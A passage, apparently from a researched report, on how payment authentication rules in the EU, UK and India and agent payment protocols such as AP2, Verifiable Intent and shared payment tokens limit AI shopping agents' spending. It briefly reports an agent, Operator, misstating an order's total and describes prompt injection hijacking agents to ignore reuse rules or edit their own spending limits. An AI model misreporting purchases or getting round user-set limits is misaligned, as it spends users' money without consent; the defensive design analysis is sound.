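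Risk-based exemptions apply to the payments that look safest, so the payments a bank authenticates start out riskier. The two groups could end up with the same fraud rate even if authentication were stopping a great deal of theft. With cards, the unauthenticated payments had more fraud despite starting out safer, so authentication may reduce fraud by more than the factor of two suggests.

Other differences between the groups point the opposite way. The unchecked payments include many that no provider picked out as safe. Providers reported 26% of unauthenticated online card payments in 2024 as outside the scope of the authentication rules, a share that the EBA and ECB consider high enough to need further investigation. The report also suggests that criminals may target payments likely to fall under a common exemption. An exemption that was safe at first could become less safe once criminals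 learned how to qualify for it.

Authenticated credit transfers had a higher fraud rate than exempt ones, but that doesn't mean authentication causes fraud. Many of the exempt transfers were between a customer's own accounts or went through secure corporate systems, which offer a thief little opportunity.

A provider could measure the effect of a check more reliably by checking a random 1% of the payments that qualify for an exemption. Comparing fraud rates between these payments and the exempted ones would show how much fraud the check prevents for payments of that kind. The provider would also learn how many genuine customers give up when they see a prompt.

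An agent's developer could do the same thing with little interruption to users. Suppose the agent asks the user about one in 20 of the purchases below its confirmation threshold, chosen at random. At five such purchases a week, that is roughly one extra question a month. From the share that users reject, the developer could estimate how many of the other purchases they would have rejected, including those too minor for anyone to complain about. The estimate would be too low if users approve out of habit without reading the question.

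### When the account holder makes the payment

Authentication is much less effective at preventing fraud when a criminal persuades the account holder to pay, for instance by phoning and pretending to be the bank, because the victim has the right phone and fingerprint and passes the check.

The EBA and ECB found that this kind of manipulation accounted for 65% of the value of credit transfer fraud in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Total transfer fraud rose 24% over the same period, to €2.5 billion. On those figures, losses from manipulation rose from about €1.3 billion to about €1.85 billion, while all other transfer fraud fell slightly. Banque de France's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), which announced the findings, says strong customer authentication still works against the fraud it was meant for, but newer kinds will need other remedies.

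Card fraud has changed less. In 2024, manipulation made up about 9% of online card fraud by value, and the theft of card details made up 56%. Verifying identity is therefore still the right check for most online card fraud.

The rise in manipulation weakens the earlier inference that a payer whose identity is verified has consented to the payment. The EBA and ECB acknowledge in a footnote that a provider can no longer automatically assume that an authenticated payment is also authorised.

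An agent's confirmation request has a similar weakness. The user approves a purchase based on the agent's summary, much as the victim of a bank scam approves a payment based on a criminal's story. The summary can be wrong even if the agent isn't dishonest. Operator, for example, understated the total for Geoffrey Fowler's eggs. If it had asked him to confirm and quoted the wrong total, he might have approved a purchase that he would have refused at the true price. The request should therefore take the price and the seller's name from the shop or the issuer, and show the actual basket where possible, so that the user can check the agent's summary.

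### What the new Regulation changes

The EU is about to replace the law behind these exemptions with a Payment Services Regulation. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that a European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December and that the full Parliament is scheduled to hold its final vote on 14 December. Most of the Regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so if that happens in January 2027, banks will have until October 2028 to comply.

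The April compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps exemptions but leaves the details open. New exemptions may depend on the level of fraud risk, the amount, whether the payment recurs, the payment channel and, in an addition to the current list, whether the payer is a consumer. The text also explicitly states that exemptions are optional.

The text does not set the limits of €100, €250 and €500 or the fraud rates that go with them. It requires the EBA to draft new technical standards within a year of the Regulation's entry into force. For transaction risk analysis, the EBA must specify when a payment counts as low risk, which methods and models providers may use, how to calculate the fraud rate, and how to divide fraud between the issuer's provider and the shop's. That division affects which provider can offer the higher limits. The EBA must also weigh fraud against the customer's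 experience, particularly for low-value payments, so the dispute that led to their limit rising from €10 to €30 may well start again.

Payment monitoring becomes stricter. The payer's provider must analyse each payment before carrying it out, and the text lists the data the provider may use, such as the customer's typical behaviour, payment history, internet address and device. The list does not mention software acting on the customer's behalf. An issuer could still detect an agent from its device or behaviour, but would have to infer this from data meant to describe a person.

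The Regulation also covers who can raise a spending limit. Customers will be able to set a maximum per payment or per period for each payment method, and the bank may not change it on its own. The Portugal Brief explains that if a customer raises the limit through an app or by phone, the new limit takes effect only after a delay, four hours by default, so that a scammer who talks the customer into it cannot empty the account immediately. The customer can shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change is delayed too. Under the Council's text, raising a limit remotely also requires strong customer authentication.

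An agent's limits need the same protection. A household's $50 confirmation threshold is of little use if the agent can edit the setting itself or get it changed with a quick "yes" in the middle of a purchase. Raising the threshold should take a separate step that only the user can perform. A delay would also help, because a user who wants to finish one $120 order is in a poor position to set the threshold for the rest of the year.

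## Permissions given once for later payments

A payer can also authenticate once and agree to later payments. The bank then allows those payments without a new check, as long as they stay within what the payer agreed to. Agent spending works in much the same way, because the user sets the conditions beforehand and is usually absent when the agent pays.

Payers in the UK can use four arrangements of this kind, and the first three also exist in the EU.

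| Arrangement | Fixed in advance | May vary | How the payer cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted payee (Article 13) | Payee | Amount, date and number of payments | Removes the payee from the list held by the bank |
| Fixed recurring payment (Article 14) | Payee and amount | Number of payments | Withdraws consent to the series |
| Merchant-initiated card charge | Merchant and terms of the agreement | Amount and date, within those terms | Cancels with the merchant or withdraws consent through the issuer |
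| UK variable recurring payment | Payee, maximum per payment and per period, expiry date if any | Amount and date, within the limits | Revokes the permission at the bank or through the firm that set it up |

### Trusted payees and fixed amounts

Under Article 13 of the European Commission's technical standards, payers can keep a list of trusted payees with their bank. The bank may skip strong customer authentication for payments to anyone on the list, whatever their amount or number. A household that lists its grocer could spend €60 there one Friday and €400 the next without strong authentication for either payment.

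Article 14 is narrower, since it covers only a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, such as €12.99 a month for a streaming service. If the price rises to €14.99, the payer has to authenticate again. Grocery orders rarely cost the same from week to week, so this exemption is better suited to an agent that manages subscriptions than to one that buys groceries.

Payers must fully authenticate when they create or change a list of trusted payees, and when they create or change a fixed series of payments or make its first payment. There is no exception for small sums, so a household that plans to spend only €5 at a shop must still authenticate fully to add it to the list.

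This is a useful safeguard because an agent can spend at the shops its user has listed but can't add a shop by itself. The safeguard fails if the agent can complete the bank's check, for example because it can read the user's text messages and knows the password.

A listed payee may also sell almost anything. A bank can treat a large online marketplace as a single payee, so listing it in order to buy coffee would also cover a €900 television.

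Removing a payee changes the list, so on a literal reading it also requires authentication. Under the EU payments directive, the payer can cancel a fixed series by withdrawing consent, and any later payment then counts as unauthorised.

### Charges that the merchant starts

In a merchant-initiated charge, the merchant sends the payment request under an agreement that the cardholder authenticated earlier. A phone company might charge a saved card for whatever the customer used that month, or a car hire firm might bill a motorway toll after the customer returns the car. Strong customer authentication applies when the payer initiates an electronic payment, so these charges fall outside the rule and don't need an exemption. Only the agreement limits the amount, and it may not set a maximum.

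Reply's *Agentic checkout beyond the hype*, a consultancy's guide for European firms, suggests treating agents' card payments as merchant-initiated, provided the customer's consent explicitly covers the agent. This would suit a grocer that charges the household every Friday under a standing order. It is harder to justify when the agent fills the basket and clicks "buy", because the buyer's side then decides to pay. Calling such a payment merchant-initiated would avoid the authentication rule without making the payment any safer. Merchant-initiated charges already have a fraud rate several times that of payments to trusted payees.

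### Limits that the bank enforces

Variable recurring payments take money directly from a UK bank account. A payment initiation provider sets up the permission, and the customer authenticates it with their bank. These providers are regulated firms that instruct payments from their customers' accounts.

Under Open Banking's *VRP Payments with SCA exemption* (2026), the technical standard for these payments, the permission specifies the payee, the payee's account, a maximum per payment and a maximum per period. The period can be anything from a day to a year. The permission may have an expiry date. The provider can fill in these values, but the customer must be able to change them.

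The bank must reject any payment outside the limits. For payments within them, it normally relies on the trusted-payee exemption and may demand a new check only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected fraud. The limits therefore cap spending, and the standard has no confirmation threshold.

The standard also reduces the first limit when a permission starts partway through a calendar period. If a household sets a monthly limit of £200 on 16 June, the limit for the rest of June is £100, because half the month is left. Later months get the full £200, so the limit has the same weakness as a daily limit that resets at midnight. A weekly limit of £80 would help, and banks must support several limits in one permission.

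These limits also have a legal purpose. A payment initiation provider needs the customer's explicit consent for each payment, but the customer has seen only the conditions. OBIE's *Variable Recurring Payments (VRPs)*, an earlier design paper from the body that developed the UK's open banking standards, explains when the original consent is enough. The payee must be fixed, the number or frequency of payments fixed or capped, and the value clearly limited. If the limits are unreasonably loose, the provider can no longer treat each payment as if the customer had explicitly consented to it. The 2026 standard keeps the conditions on payee and value but does not list the one on frequency.

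By that reasoning, "groceries from this shop, up to £80 a week" is a good instruction for an agent and "whatever we need, up to £5,000" is a poor one. The second has a limit but doesn't specify which purchases the household agreed to.

Face recognition can work so fast that the phone approves the permission before the customer has read it. Open Banking therefore says the bank should delay the scan or have the customer tap a button first. An agent's confirmation request needs the same precaution.

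Customers can cancel a permission through either the provider or the bank, so they can go to the bank if the provider is slow to respond. OBIE also recommends that providers check for permissions that have been unused for a while and decide whether to alert the customer or revoke the permission. Households will probably forget some of the permissions they give to agents, so this check would be worth copying.

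The main obstacle for a shopping agent is that each permission is tied to one payee. A household that uses five shops needs five permissions, and five monthly limits of £200 add up to £1,000. An agent that looks for the best price among unfamiliar shops would have to ask its user for a new permission for each shop it wants to buy from.

Few shops are likely to accept payments under these permissions yet. The UK Payments Initiative, an industry scheme for paying businesses and government this way, launched on 2 June 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *UK Payments Initiative UK banks and fintechs launch new payment scheme* (2026). Its first uses are payments to government bodies, utilities, charities and financial firms, as The Paypers' *UK banks and fintechs launch open banking payment scheme* reports. HM Treasury wants to give providers a legal right to lodge such permissions with banks.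 Banks could charge for this, except when customers move money between their own accounts.

### India's threshold for recurring payments

In India, a payer can give a standing permission for recurring payments but must authenticate again for any payment above a set amount. The rules are in the Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), a set of directions it issued on 21 April to replace eight earlier circulars. The rules cover recurring payments by card, prepaid wallet and UPI, the country's instant payment system.

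The customer registers an "e-mandate", a permission for a series of payments, by passing an extra authentication check. The first payment also needs a check, though the issuer may combine the two checks. After that, payments of up to ₹15,000 (less than $200) go through without a check, and anything larger requires the customer to authenticate again. The threshold is ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills.

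A mandate can be for a fixed or a variable amount. If the amount varies, the issuer must let the customer set a maximum for each payment. Suppose a customer sets a maximum of ₹8,000 for electricity. A ₹6,000 bill goes through without authentication, but the mandate doesn't cover a ₹9,000 bill, even though it is well below ₹15,000. A customer with a mandate for fixed school fees of ₹20,000 still has to authenticate each payment because each one exceeds ₹15,000. In agent terms, the customer's maximum is a spending cap and the central bank's ₹15,000 is a confirmation threshold.

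The higher threshold for three categories shows that the right amount can depend on what the payment is for. The Reserve Bank does not explain its choice, but these payments go towards the customer's own policy, investments or debts, which makes them less attractive to a thief. An agent could have a higher threshold for the electricity bill than for gift cards.

India also requires the issuer to notify the customer at least 24 hours before each payment, giving the merchant's name, the amount, and the date and time of the charge. The customer can then opt out of that payment or the whole mandate. The issuer sends another message after the payment. The only exceptions to the advance notice are automatic top-ups of FASTag, which pays road tolls, and of the National Common Mobility Card, a travel card. This is probably because a low balance triggers the top-up, and a driver at a toll gate can't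 wait a day for it.

Advance notice is a middle course between asking for approval and not asking, since the payment goes ahead unless the customer objects. An agent could send the household its basket on Thursday and place the order on Friday if nobody objected. The household would have a day to spot a mistake, such as a catering-size tin of coffee, provided the message listed the items and somebody read it. A day's notice would not work for a flight whose price could change within the hour.

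Some parts of the Indian rules would be a poor model for agents. Customers must authenticate to opt out of a payment, just as they must to change or withdraw a mandate. This may stop someone else with the customer's phone from cancelling an insurance payment. Stopping an agent's grocery order is seldom as harmful, so one tap should be enough. Only loosening the agent's limits needs full authentication.

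The rules also lack a running total. A merchant with a suitable mandate could take ₹14,000 three times in a week without triggering a check, although the customer would get a notice each time. Other limits the customer has set do not apply to these payments either. A household that gave its agent a monthly budget would reasonably expect that budget to cover every purchase, including those made under older permissions.

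### Whether an agent's payment can meet the rules

Neither the EU nor the UK has separate authentication rules for agents, so lawyers have to apply the existing ones. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) considers such payments permissible in the EU but says it is still an open question what counts as valid authorisation once the customer has delegated the task. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) says that no current EU or UK rule explicitly provides for authentication initiated by anything other than a human.

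Lawyers disagree about how far firms can go without new rules. David Tilbury of Pinsent Masons is the most optimistic. Besides checking the consumer once at set-up, he suggests either storing proof of that check in a token for the agent to use in later payments or relying on the trusted-payee exemption. Freshfields also proposes tokens, limited in time and scope, but warns that firms may need guidance from regulators to be sure they comply. In another analysis, Pinsent Masons expects new rules on consent and authorisation for agents' payments.

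The trusted-payee exemption looks the safest of these options because Article 13 expressly allows later payments to a listed payee without a check. The exemption applies only where "the payer initiates" the payment, and Tilbury describes the agent as initiating transactions. But if the law treats the agent as the payer's tool, like a browser or a banking app, the payer still initiates the payment.

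The argument for the token is weaker. Tilbury himself notes that strong customer authentication requires the payer to be aware of the amount and the payee. A user who passes a check in January can't know the amount or payee of a $120 order that the agent places in March with a shop it has just found. The argument is stronger if the token names the shop and a maximum amount, but the token then closely resembles a variable recurring payment. Reply similarly concludes that, under EU rules, an autonomous purchase needs either a definite amount and payee or a permission authorised beforehand.

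In practice, the answer depends on the purchase:

- **A repeat order from a listed grocer** can go through under the trusted-payee exemption, if the bank offers it.
- **A small or low-risk purchase from a new shop** may qualify for one of the other exemptions, which do not depend on who chose the goods.
- **A €700 purchase from a new shop** is too large for those exemptions, so the user will normally have to authenticate it.

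None of this determines whether the user wanted the purchase, or who pays if they didn't. Osborne Clarke expects disputes over whether the user authorised the particular payee, amount and timing. It recommends limits on amount and frequency, lists of permitted payees, conditions that trigger additional verification, and a full record of what the user agreed to. Agent payment protocols are designed to provide that record with digitally signed mandates.

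### What regulators said in 2026

UK regulators have given firms issues to consider but have not yet decided whether an agent's payment meets the authentication rules. In March the FCA said it would consider whether regulation needs to change to support such payments. Payment Expert's *FCA 2026 payments regulatory priorities report* (2026) describes this as a notable step for a regulator that had preferred to apply existing rules to new technology.

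HM Treasury's July consultation, which also covers agents, repeats the government's commitment to revoke the UK regulations on strong customer authentication so that the FCA can replace them with "outcomes-based" rules. It cites an earlier government review, which found that the technical standards had reduced fraud but made payments more burdensome. If the FCA's new rules set a result, such as a low rate of fraud, and let firms choose the method, an agent's inability to provide a fingerprint may matter less.

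The FCA plans a framework for agentic finance that covers agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). On 23 November, it published its expectations for firms and technology providers in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). They should also consider whether it is appropriate to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet it controls, so two banks could reach different answers about the same agent.

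The FCA also warned that a developer may need FCA authorisation if its agent provides payment services, even if the developer calls itself a technology company. A week later, the FCA stressed that agents need clear limits to protect consumers and gave firms examples of good and poor practice, according to O'Hanlon (2026) in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

The EU has said less about this. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* reports that in November 2025 the EBA saw no immediate need for new guidelines after comparing the EU's AI Act with banking and payments law. The comparison concerned AI in general, so it shows little about the EBA's view of shopping agents. The EBA will still have to write new authentication standards under the Payment Services Regulation, and could use them to settle when a permission given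 to an agent covers a later payment.

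## Signed mandates in agent payment protocols

A signed mandate lets a shop or card network check what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and version 0.2 sets out how users and agents sign these mandates and how other companies check them. The protocol has fields for a maximum payment and a total budget, but the user and the agent's developer set the amounts.

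A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed a mandate and whether it has changed since, but not whether the signer read it first.

### Five roles and two mandates

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work of a purchase among five roles:

- **Shopping agent:** finds the products, fills the basket and carries out the purchase.
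- **Credential provider:** holds the user's payment details, as a digital wallet does, and releases them for approved purchases.
- **Merchant:** sets the prices, supplies the basket and completes the order.
- **Merchant payment processor:** handles the payment for the merchant.
- **Trusted surface:** the screen on which the user approves a mandate.

One company can take on several or all five of these roles. An agent's developer might also store the user's card and run the approval screen, in which case it would be checking its own agent's purchases.

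Every purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods, and the payment mandate covers the money.

| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| What it permits | Particular goods from a particular shop | A payment of a certain amount, to a certain payee, from a certain card or account |
| Who checks it | Merchant | Credential provider, card network (if there is one) and merchant payment processor |

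Any limit on the amount goes in the payment mandate, so the shop can check the goods without learning the most the user would pay. A shop that knew a user would spend up to $200 on a pair of shoes would have little reason to offer them for $150. The protection is incomplete because a shop that acts as its own payment processor also receives the payment mandate.

The final payment mandate also contains a hash of the basket, a short code computed from the list of goods and prices that the shop has signed. Any change to the basket produces a different hash, so a thief or a faulty agent can't use a payment mandate for one basket to pay for another.

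### When the user is present

Suppose the household's agent has put the catering-size tin of coffee in the basket, and somebody is at home to approve the $120 order. AP2 gives an example of how such a purchase would work:

1. The agent fills the basket, and the shop signs a list of the goods and prices.
2. The agent chooses one of the cards that the credential provider offers and drafts the two mandates.
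3. The trusted surface shows the mandates to the user, who approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs them with the user's key.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token, a restricted stand-in for the card number.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the current basket.
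6. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the payment. The shop and the processor each send the agent a signed receipt.

If the shop changes a price after the user approves the basket, the hash no longer matches and the shop must reject the mandate. The issuer can still require a 3-D Secure check, which the user completes somewhere trustworthy, such as the bank's app.

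European banks already tie their authentication checks to the amount and payee. AP2 also includes the goods, so the user can notice an unwanted item before paying for it. But an ordinary online checkout also shows the buyer the basket, and according to the specification, such a checkout can often replace the whole AP2 procedure. Signed mandates are more useful when the user is away.

### When the user signs in advance

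In AP2, a user who won't be present for a purchase first approves "open" mandates that set conditions for it. The agent later signs "closed" mandates, each for one final purchase.

In the protocol's sample documents, a user wants a pair of limited-edition gold trainers from a particular shop and will pay up to $200.

1. The agent tells the user what it believes they want. It drafts an open checkout mandate that names the shoes and the shop, and an open payment mandate with the $200 maximum.
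2. The user approves both on the trusted surface and leaves.
3. The agent finds the shoes for $199, and the shop signs the basket.
4. The agent drafts closed mandates for that basket and signs them with its own key. The open mandates name this key, so no other agent can use them.
5. The credential provider receives both the open and the closed payment mandate. It checks that $199 is within the limit and that the user has allowed this shop, then releases a payment token.
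6. The shop checks the closed checkout mandate against the basket and against the user's conditions. The payment then goes through as before.

The user's approval now covers only the conditions, and the agent's signature on the final purchase shows that the agent chose it. The conditions therefore have to include everything the user cares about.

An open checkout mandate can list the acceptable products for each item, by product number, along with a quantity. In one example, the user wants one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket with the red shoes and the socks passes, but a basket with both pairs of shoes fails, as does one with shoes but no socks.

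If a household listed its usual coffee and two acceptable substitutes, the shop would reject a basket containing any other product number, including that of the catering-size tin. But the household would have to predict every substitute it might accept. A household that just wants "the usual groceries" may prefer to omit the list, and then the shop has no condition on the goods to check.

### Where the amount goes

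AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines two conditions that include an amount. The user can also fix the exact payment, because an open mandate may include any field of the closed mandate, and the agent may not later change the fields it includes.

| Field in the open mandate | What it limits | How the verifier checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | Each payment | The payment must be no more than the maximum, and no less than the minimum if there is one |
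| Budget | All payments under the mandate | This payment plus all earlier ones must not exceed the maximum |
| Payment amount | Each payment, to one exact figure | The final amount must be the same |

All three are optional. An amount range must have a maximum, but a mandate doesn't need an amount range, so a user can validly sign an open mandate with no spending limit. The protocol doesn't set or recommend a figure. The amounts in its documentation, such as $200 for the trainers or $1,000 for two concert tickets, are only examples.

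The amount range applies to the whole payment, including delivery and tips. A $20 maximum would have stopped Operator's egg order, because the tip and fees more than doubled its price. Geoffrey Fowler hadn't permitted any purchase, so under AP2 there should have been no mandate. But a missing mandate blocks a purchase only if the shop requires one.

The budget resembles a bank's running total, but it counts the purchase in progress, so an agent with a $150 budget can't spend more than $150. The budget also never resets, so approving one large order doesn't erase the record of the small ones before it. Once the agent has spent the budget, the user has to sign a new mandate.

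A budget is meant for use with a recurrence condition, which lets the agent use the same mandate repeatedly. The user chooses how often, from daily to annually or "on demand", and can set a maximum number of payments. Suppose a household allows one grocery order a week, of up to $60, with a total budget of $500. If every order costs $55, the first nine come to $495 and the credential provider refuses the tenth, although $55 is below the limit for a single order.

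AP2 has no standard condition for a household that wants to spend up to $80 a week in as many orders as it likes. A weekly mandate requires payments to be about a week apart, so the agent couldn't place a $50 order on Monday and a $10 one on Thursday. An on-demand mandate allows both orders, but its budget covers the whole life of the mandate rather than each week. The UK's variable recurring payments handle this case better because the bank enforces a maximum per period. Developers can define new conditions for AP2, but a verifier must treat any condition it doesn't recognise as failed, so a new condition is of little use until credential providers support it.

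The specification is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, and the sample mandate writes $200 as 20000. But the short example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which is not a whole number and would be about a dollar if read as cents. The specification gives no unit for the budget, and its example is 1000.00. If one company writes a $1,000 budget in cents and another reads the figure as dollars, the agent can spend $100,000. This should be easy to correct in a later version, but until then developers should test how each verifier reads the number.

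### Who keeps the total

A verifier can check an amount range from a single payment. Checking a budget requires a record of every earlier payment under the mandate, which not all verifiers have. Farigate, a small vendor of software for checking mandates, records budgets and recurrence limits as evidence but doesn't yet enforce them. If the verifier doesn't enforce budgets, a household with a $500 budget is protected only if another party in the payment chain tracks the total spent.

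The spending total is easiest to keep if all the payments go through the same credential provider. A mandate may allow several payment methods, such as a card and an instant bank transfer, and if different companies provide them, each company sees only part of the spending. Separate contactless allowances for a bank customer's card and phone create the same problem.

Replacing a mandate can also give the agent more money than the user expects. Dakota, a company with its own payment mandate system, used to require customers to cancel a mandate and create another to change a limit. The new mandate started with nothing spent, so the agent could spend the whole new limit. Dakota now lets customers amend a mandate and keeps the earlier spending on record. If an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and the customer raises the limit to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left. AP2 has no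 equivalent rule for budgets, so a developer would have to carry the spending over and show the user both figures.

### When the price exceeds the limit

If the trainers cost $210 when the agent reaches the checkout, the credential provider must refuse to release a payment token. It sends the agent a signed receipt with an error code, and the code affects what happens next.

AP2 uses the error code "invalid_mandate" to end an attempt at a purchase that the mandate does not permit. It uses "unresolved_constraint" when the verifier doesn't recognise a condition or can't confirm that the purchase meets it. After that second error, the agent may bring the user back to approve the final purchase directly. A price of $210 against a limit of $200 seems to call for "invalid_mandate", since the verifier can confirm that the purchase breaks the condition. But the wording is ambiguous enough that two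 credential providers could respond differently to the same basket.

The verifier therefore treats the limit in an open mandate as a spending cap. The agent's developer can still use it as a confirmation threshold. The agent can detect that $210 exceeds the limit before it submits anything, so it could ask the user to approve the final basket, as in a purchase with the user present. The protocol allows this but doesn't require it, so one agent might message its user about the trainers while another keeps waiting for the price to fall.

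A developer could reproduce a $50 confirmation threshold by having the user sign an open mandate for payments of up to $50. The agent would then need the user's direct approval for a $120 purchase. A $200 cap is harder to reproduce because a user who is present can still approve a $250 purchase. If the household wants that payment to fail even with the user's approval, its credential provider or issuer has to apply a separate limit.

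An earlier version of AP2 came closer to having a confirmation setting. Docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, the documentation for a third-party code library, describes a yes-or-no field for whether the agent could buy without further approval once it had met the user's conditions. The field didn't contain an amount, so a developer who wanted the agent to ask before spending more than $50 had to write that rule separately.

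A shop can also make the user return to confirm the conditions or add information if a request is too vague for the shop to be sure it can fulfil it, for instance because it doesn't name a specific product. This is a sensible reason to interrupt somebody, and it doesn't depend on price, so a $15 order for "a phone case" may need a question more than a $150 order for an exact model.

### Expiry and reuse

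An open mandate is a standing permission to spend, so AP2 recommends that it expire as soon as the agent could reasonably finish the task. The sample mandate for the trainers lasts one hour, and the agent signs the payment 13 seconds after the user signs the mandate. An agent waiting for a price to drop might need a mandate that lasts weeks, and the specification sets no maximum.

Agents should also give users a way to manage their active mandates, and the specification stresses notifying users even when the agent acts alone. It does not specify whether users can manage mandates anywhere else. Without another way to cancel, such as through the bank as with UK variable recurring payments, an AP2 user may have to rely on the agent's own app, which is a poor arrangement if the agent has gone wrong.

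A single-purchase limit would offer little protection without a rule against reusing the mandate. Suppose a user signs a mandate for two concert tickets at up to $1,000, and the agent tries to buy them from two ticket sites at once. Each site receives a valid mandate, and its price is within the limit. If both accept, the user has four tickets and may have spent up to $2,000.

AP2 therefore forbids an agent to present an open mandate again until it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt. After a successful purchase, the agent normally retires the mandate. Repeated payments under a recurrence condition are presumably an exception, although the rule as written doesn't include one. The drawback is that if the first ticket site never answers, the agent has to wait while the other site sells out.

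The rule about reuse is weak because it relies on the shopping agent to follow it, and AP2's security notes treat every agent as a potential attacker. They assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message hijacks an agent's instructions. A hijacked agent might well ignore the rule.

The notes suggest that ordinary code, separate from the language model, should control the agent's signing key and refuse to sign overlapping purchases, and that the receipts must be kept where the model can't tamper with them. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may also reject duplicates, but they don't have to. According to the notes, checking the conditions strictly limits the worst possible loss even if an attacker misleads the agent, but this is true only if the mandate includes an amount and somebody other than the agent stops the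 mandate from being used twice.

### An approval screen without a language model

AP2 allows a language model to run the shop, the credential provider or the payment processor, provided that ordinary code checks the mandates. The trusted surface is the only role that a language model may not perform, so ordinary code has to display the mandate, get the user's consent and produce the signature.

A signed basket addresses the risk that an agent misstates the total, as Operator did with Fowler's egg order. If a separate program displays the signed basket, the user sees the shop's total even if the agent has it wrong.

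The agent still drafts the mandate that the screen displays, so mistakes can enter before the ordinary code takes over. If the household asks for coffee and the agent writes the product number of a catering-size tin into an open mandate, the trusted surface will display that mistake. The mandate also contains a title for each product, but the shop's check compares only the product numbers. An agent that paired the tin's number with the title "ground coffee, 250 g" could get approval for one product and buy another. A trusted surface could prevent this by looking up the title in the shop's catalogue.

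A similar gap appears in one of AP2's examples, a request for a user to approve the purchase of a $150 pet rabbit in a digital wallet. The request contains the text to display and the mandate to sign separately. The wallet needs to check that they match before showing them to the user, because a faulty request could otherwise display $150 while the user signs for $1,500.

What a signature proves also depends on whose key made it. A wallet or bank app can sign with a key that belongs to the user. AP2 also permits a simpler arrangement, in which the agent's developer runs the approval screen and signs with its own key. The developer must prevent the agent from using that key without going through the screen. Even so, the signature proves only that the developer vouches for the user's consent, and the shop must decide whether to trust the developer.

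### Verifiable Intent

In March 2026, Mastercard released *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a related design it developed with Google. VI is a format for proving that a purchase stayed within the user's instructions. It uses up to three signed layers, each of which names the key that may sign the next.

- **Identity:** the credential provider links the user's card to a key on the user's device. This layer lasts about a year.
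- **Permission:** the user signs either a final purchase, in which case the permission lasts about 15 minutes, or a set of conditions, which last between 24 hours and 30 days.
- **Purchase:** if the user signed conditions, the agent signs the final purchase. This layer lasts about five minutes and has separate parts for the card network and the shop.

One of Mastercard's examples is an instruction to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. The user's signature covers the limit, and the verifiers check the amount, payee and shop when the agent makes the purchase. Descriptions such as brand, colour and size are only informational. A $320 basket would fail, but a $280 basket with a child's racket might pass if only the size in the description showed the mistake.

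The conditions on payment are much like AP2's. Borthwick, who proposes additional kinds of condition, lists the existing ones as allowed payees, amount ranges, budgets and recurrence. The clearest practical difference is the 30-day lifetime. A household with a weekly grocery order would have to sign again each month, and the agent could then show what it had bought since the last signature.

Mastercard's overview describes how a verifier checks the limit, but not whether anyone asks the user when a purchase exceeds it. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that, when the user is absent, shops will have enough information to judge whether to seek further confirmation. A shop may not be the best judge of this, because it has an interest in making the sale.

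### Shared payment tokens

In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, developed by OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, the agent's platform instead gives a payment provider the card details and a set of restrictions, and receives a token that works only within them. The protocol's *Delegate payment* requires the restrictions to include a maximum amount, a currency, a shop, a particular checkout session and an expiry time. Each token is for a single purchase. The platform must also send at least one fraud signal, such as a score for suspected card testing.

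Stripe's version is the shared payment token, which Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes as a limited reference to a payment method in the agent's Stripe account. The agent creates the token for one seller, who never sees the card number. Stripe stores the maximum amount, which *Class GrantedToken.UsageLimits* defines as the most that anyone can take with the token, and records how much the seller has already taken.

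If the seller tries to use an expired or exhausted token, the payment fails. Lago, a billing software company that accepts these tokens, tells its customers that they then need a new one to keep collecting money. The failure doesn't itself trigger a question to the user. The agent's platform may ask the user before it creates another token, or it may create one without asking.

This limit mainly protects the user from the seller. If the agent has chosen a $120 basket, its platform requests a token for about $120, and the seller can't charge $400. But the limit doesn't catch the agent's own mistakes, because it is based on what the agent has already chosen. If the agent picked a catering-size tin of coffee instead of the usual one, the token will cover the larger tin. A household that wants to limit its agent to $50 needs the agent's platform to apply that limit before it requests the token.

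The required maximum is nevertheless an advantage over AP2, where a user can sign an open mandate without one. The payment processor Adyen also requires a maximum in its own version. Worldpay, another processor, offers a version that does not support 3-D Secure or the exemptions from strong customer authentication, which could be a serious obstacle in Europe.

| | AP2, user absent | Verifiable Intent, user absent | Shared payment token |
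|---|---|---|---|
| Where the limit is | In the open payment mandate | In the conditions the user signs | In the payment provider's record of the token |
| Who chooses it | The agent drafts it and the user approves it | The user | The agent's platform |
| Who enforces it | Credential provider, card network and payment processor | The companies that check the purchase, including the card network | The payment provider |
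| What happens above it | Refusal, though the agent may bring the user back | The check fails, and the shop may seek confirmation in doubtful cases | The charge fails, and the seller needs a new token |
| How long it lasts | As short a time as the task allows | 24 hours to 30 days | Until the token's expiry time |

Mandates and tokens can work together. A credential provider could check an AP2 mandate that limits the agent to spending $200, then issue a token that limits the shop to charging $199, the price of a pair of trainers.

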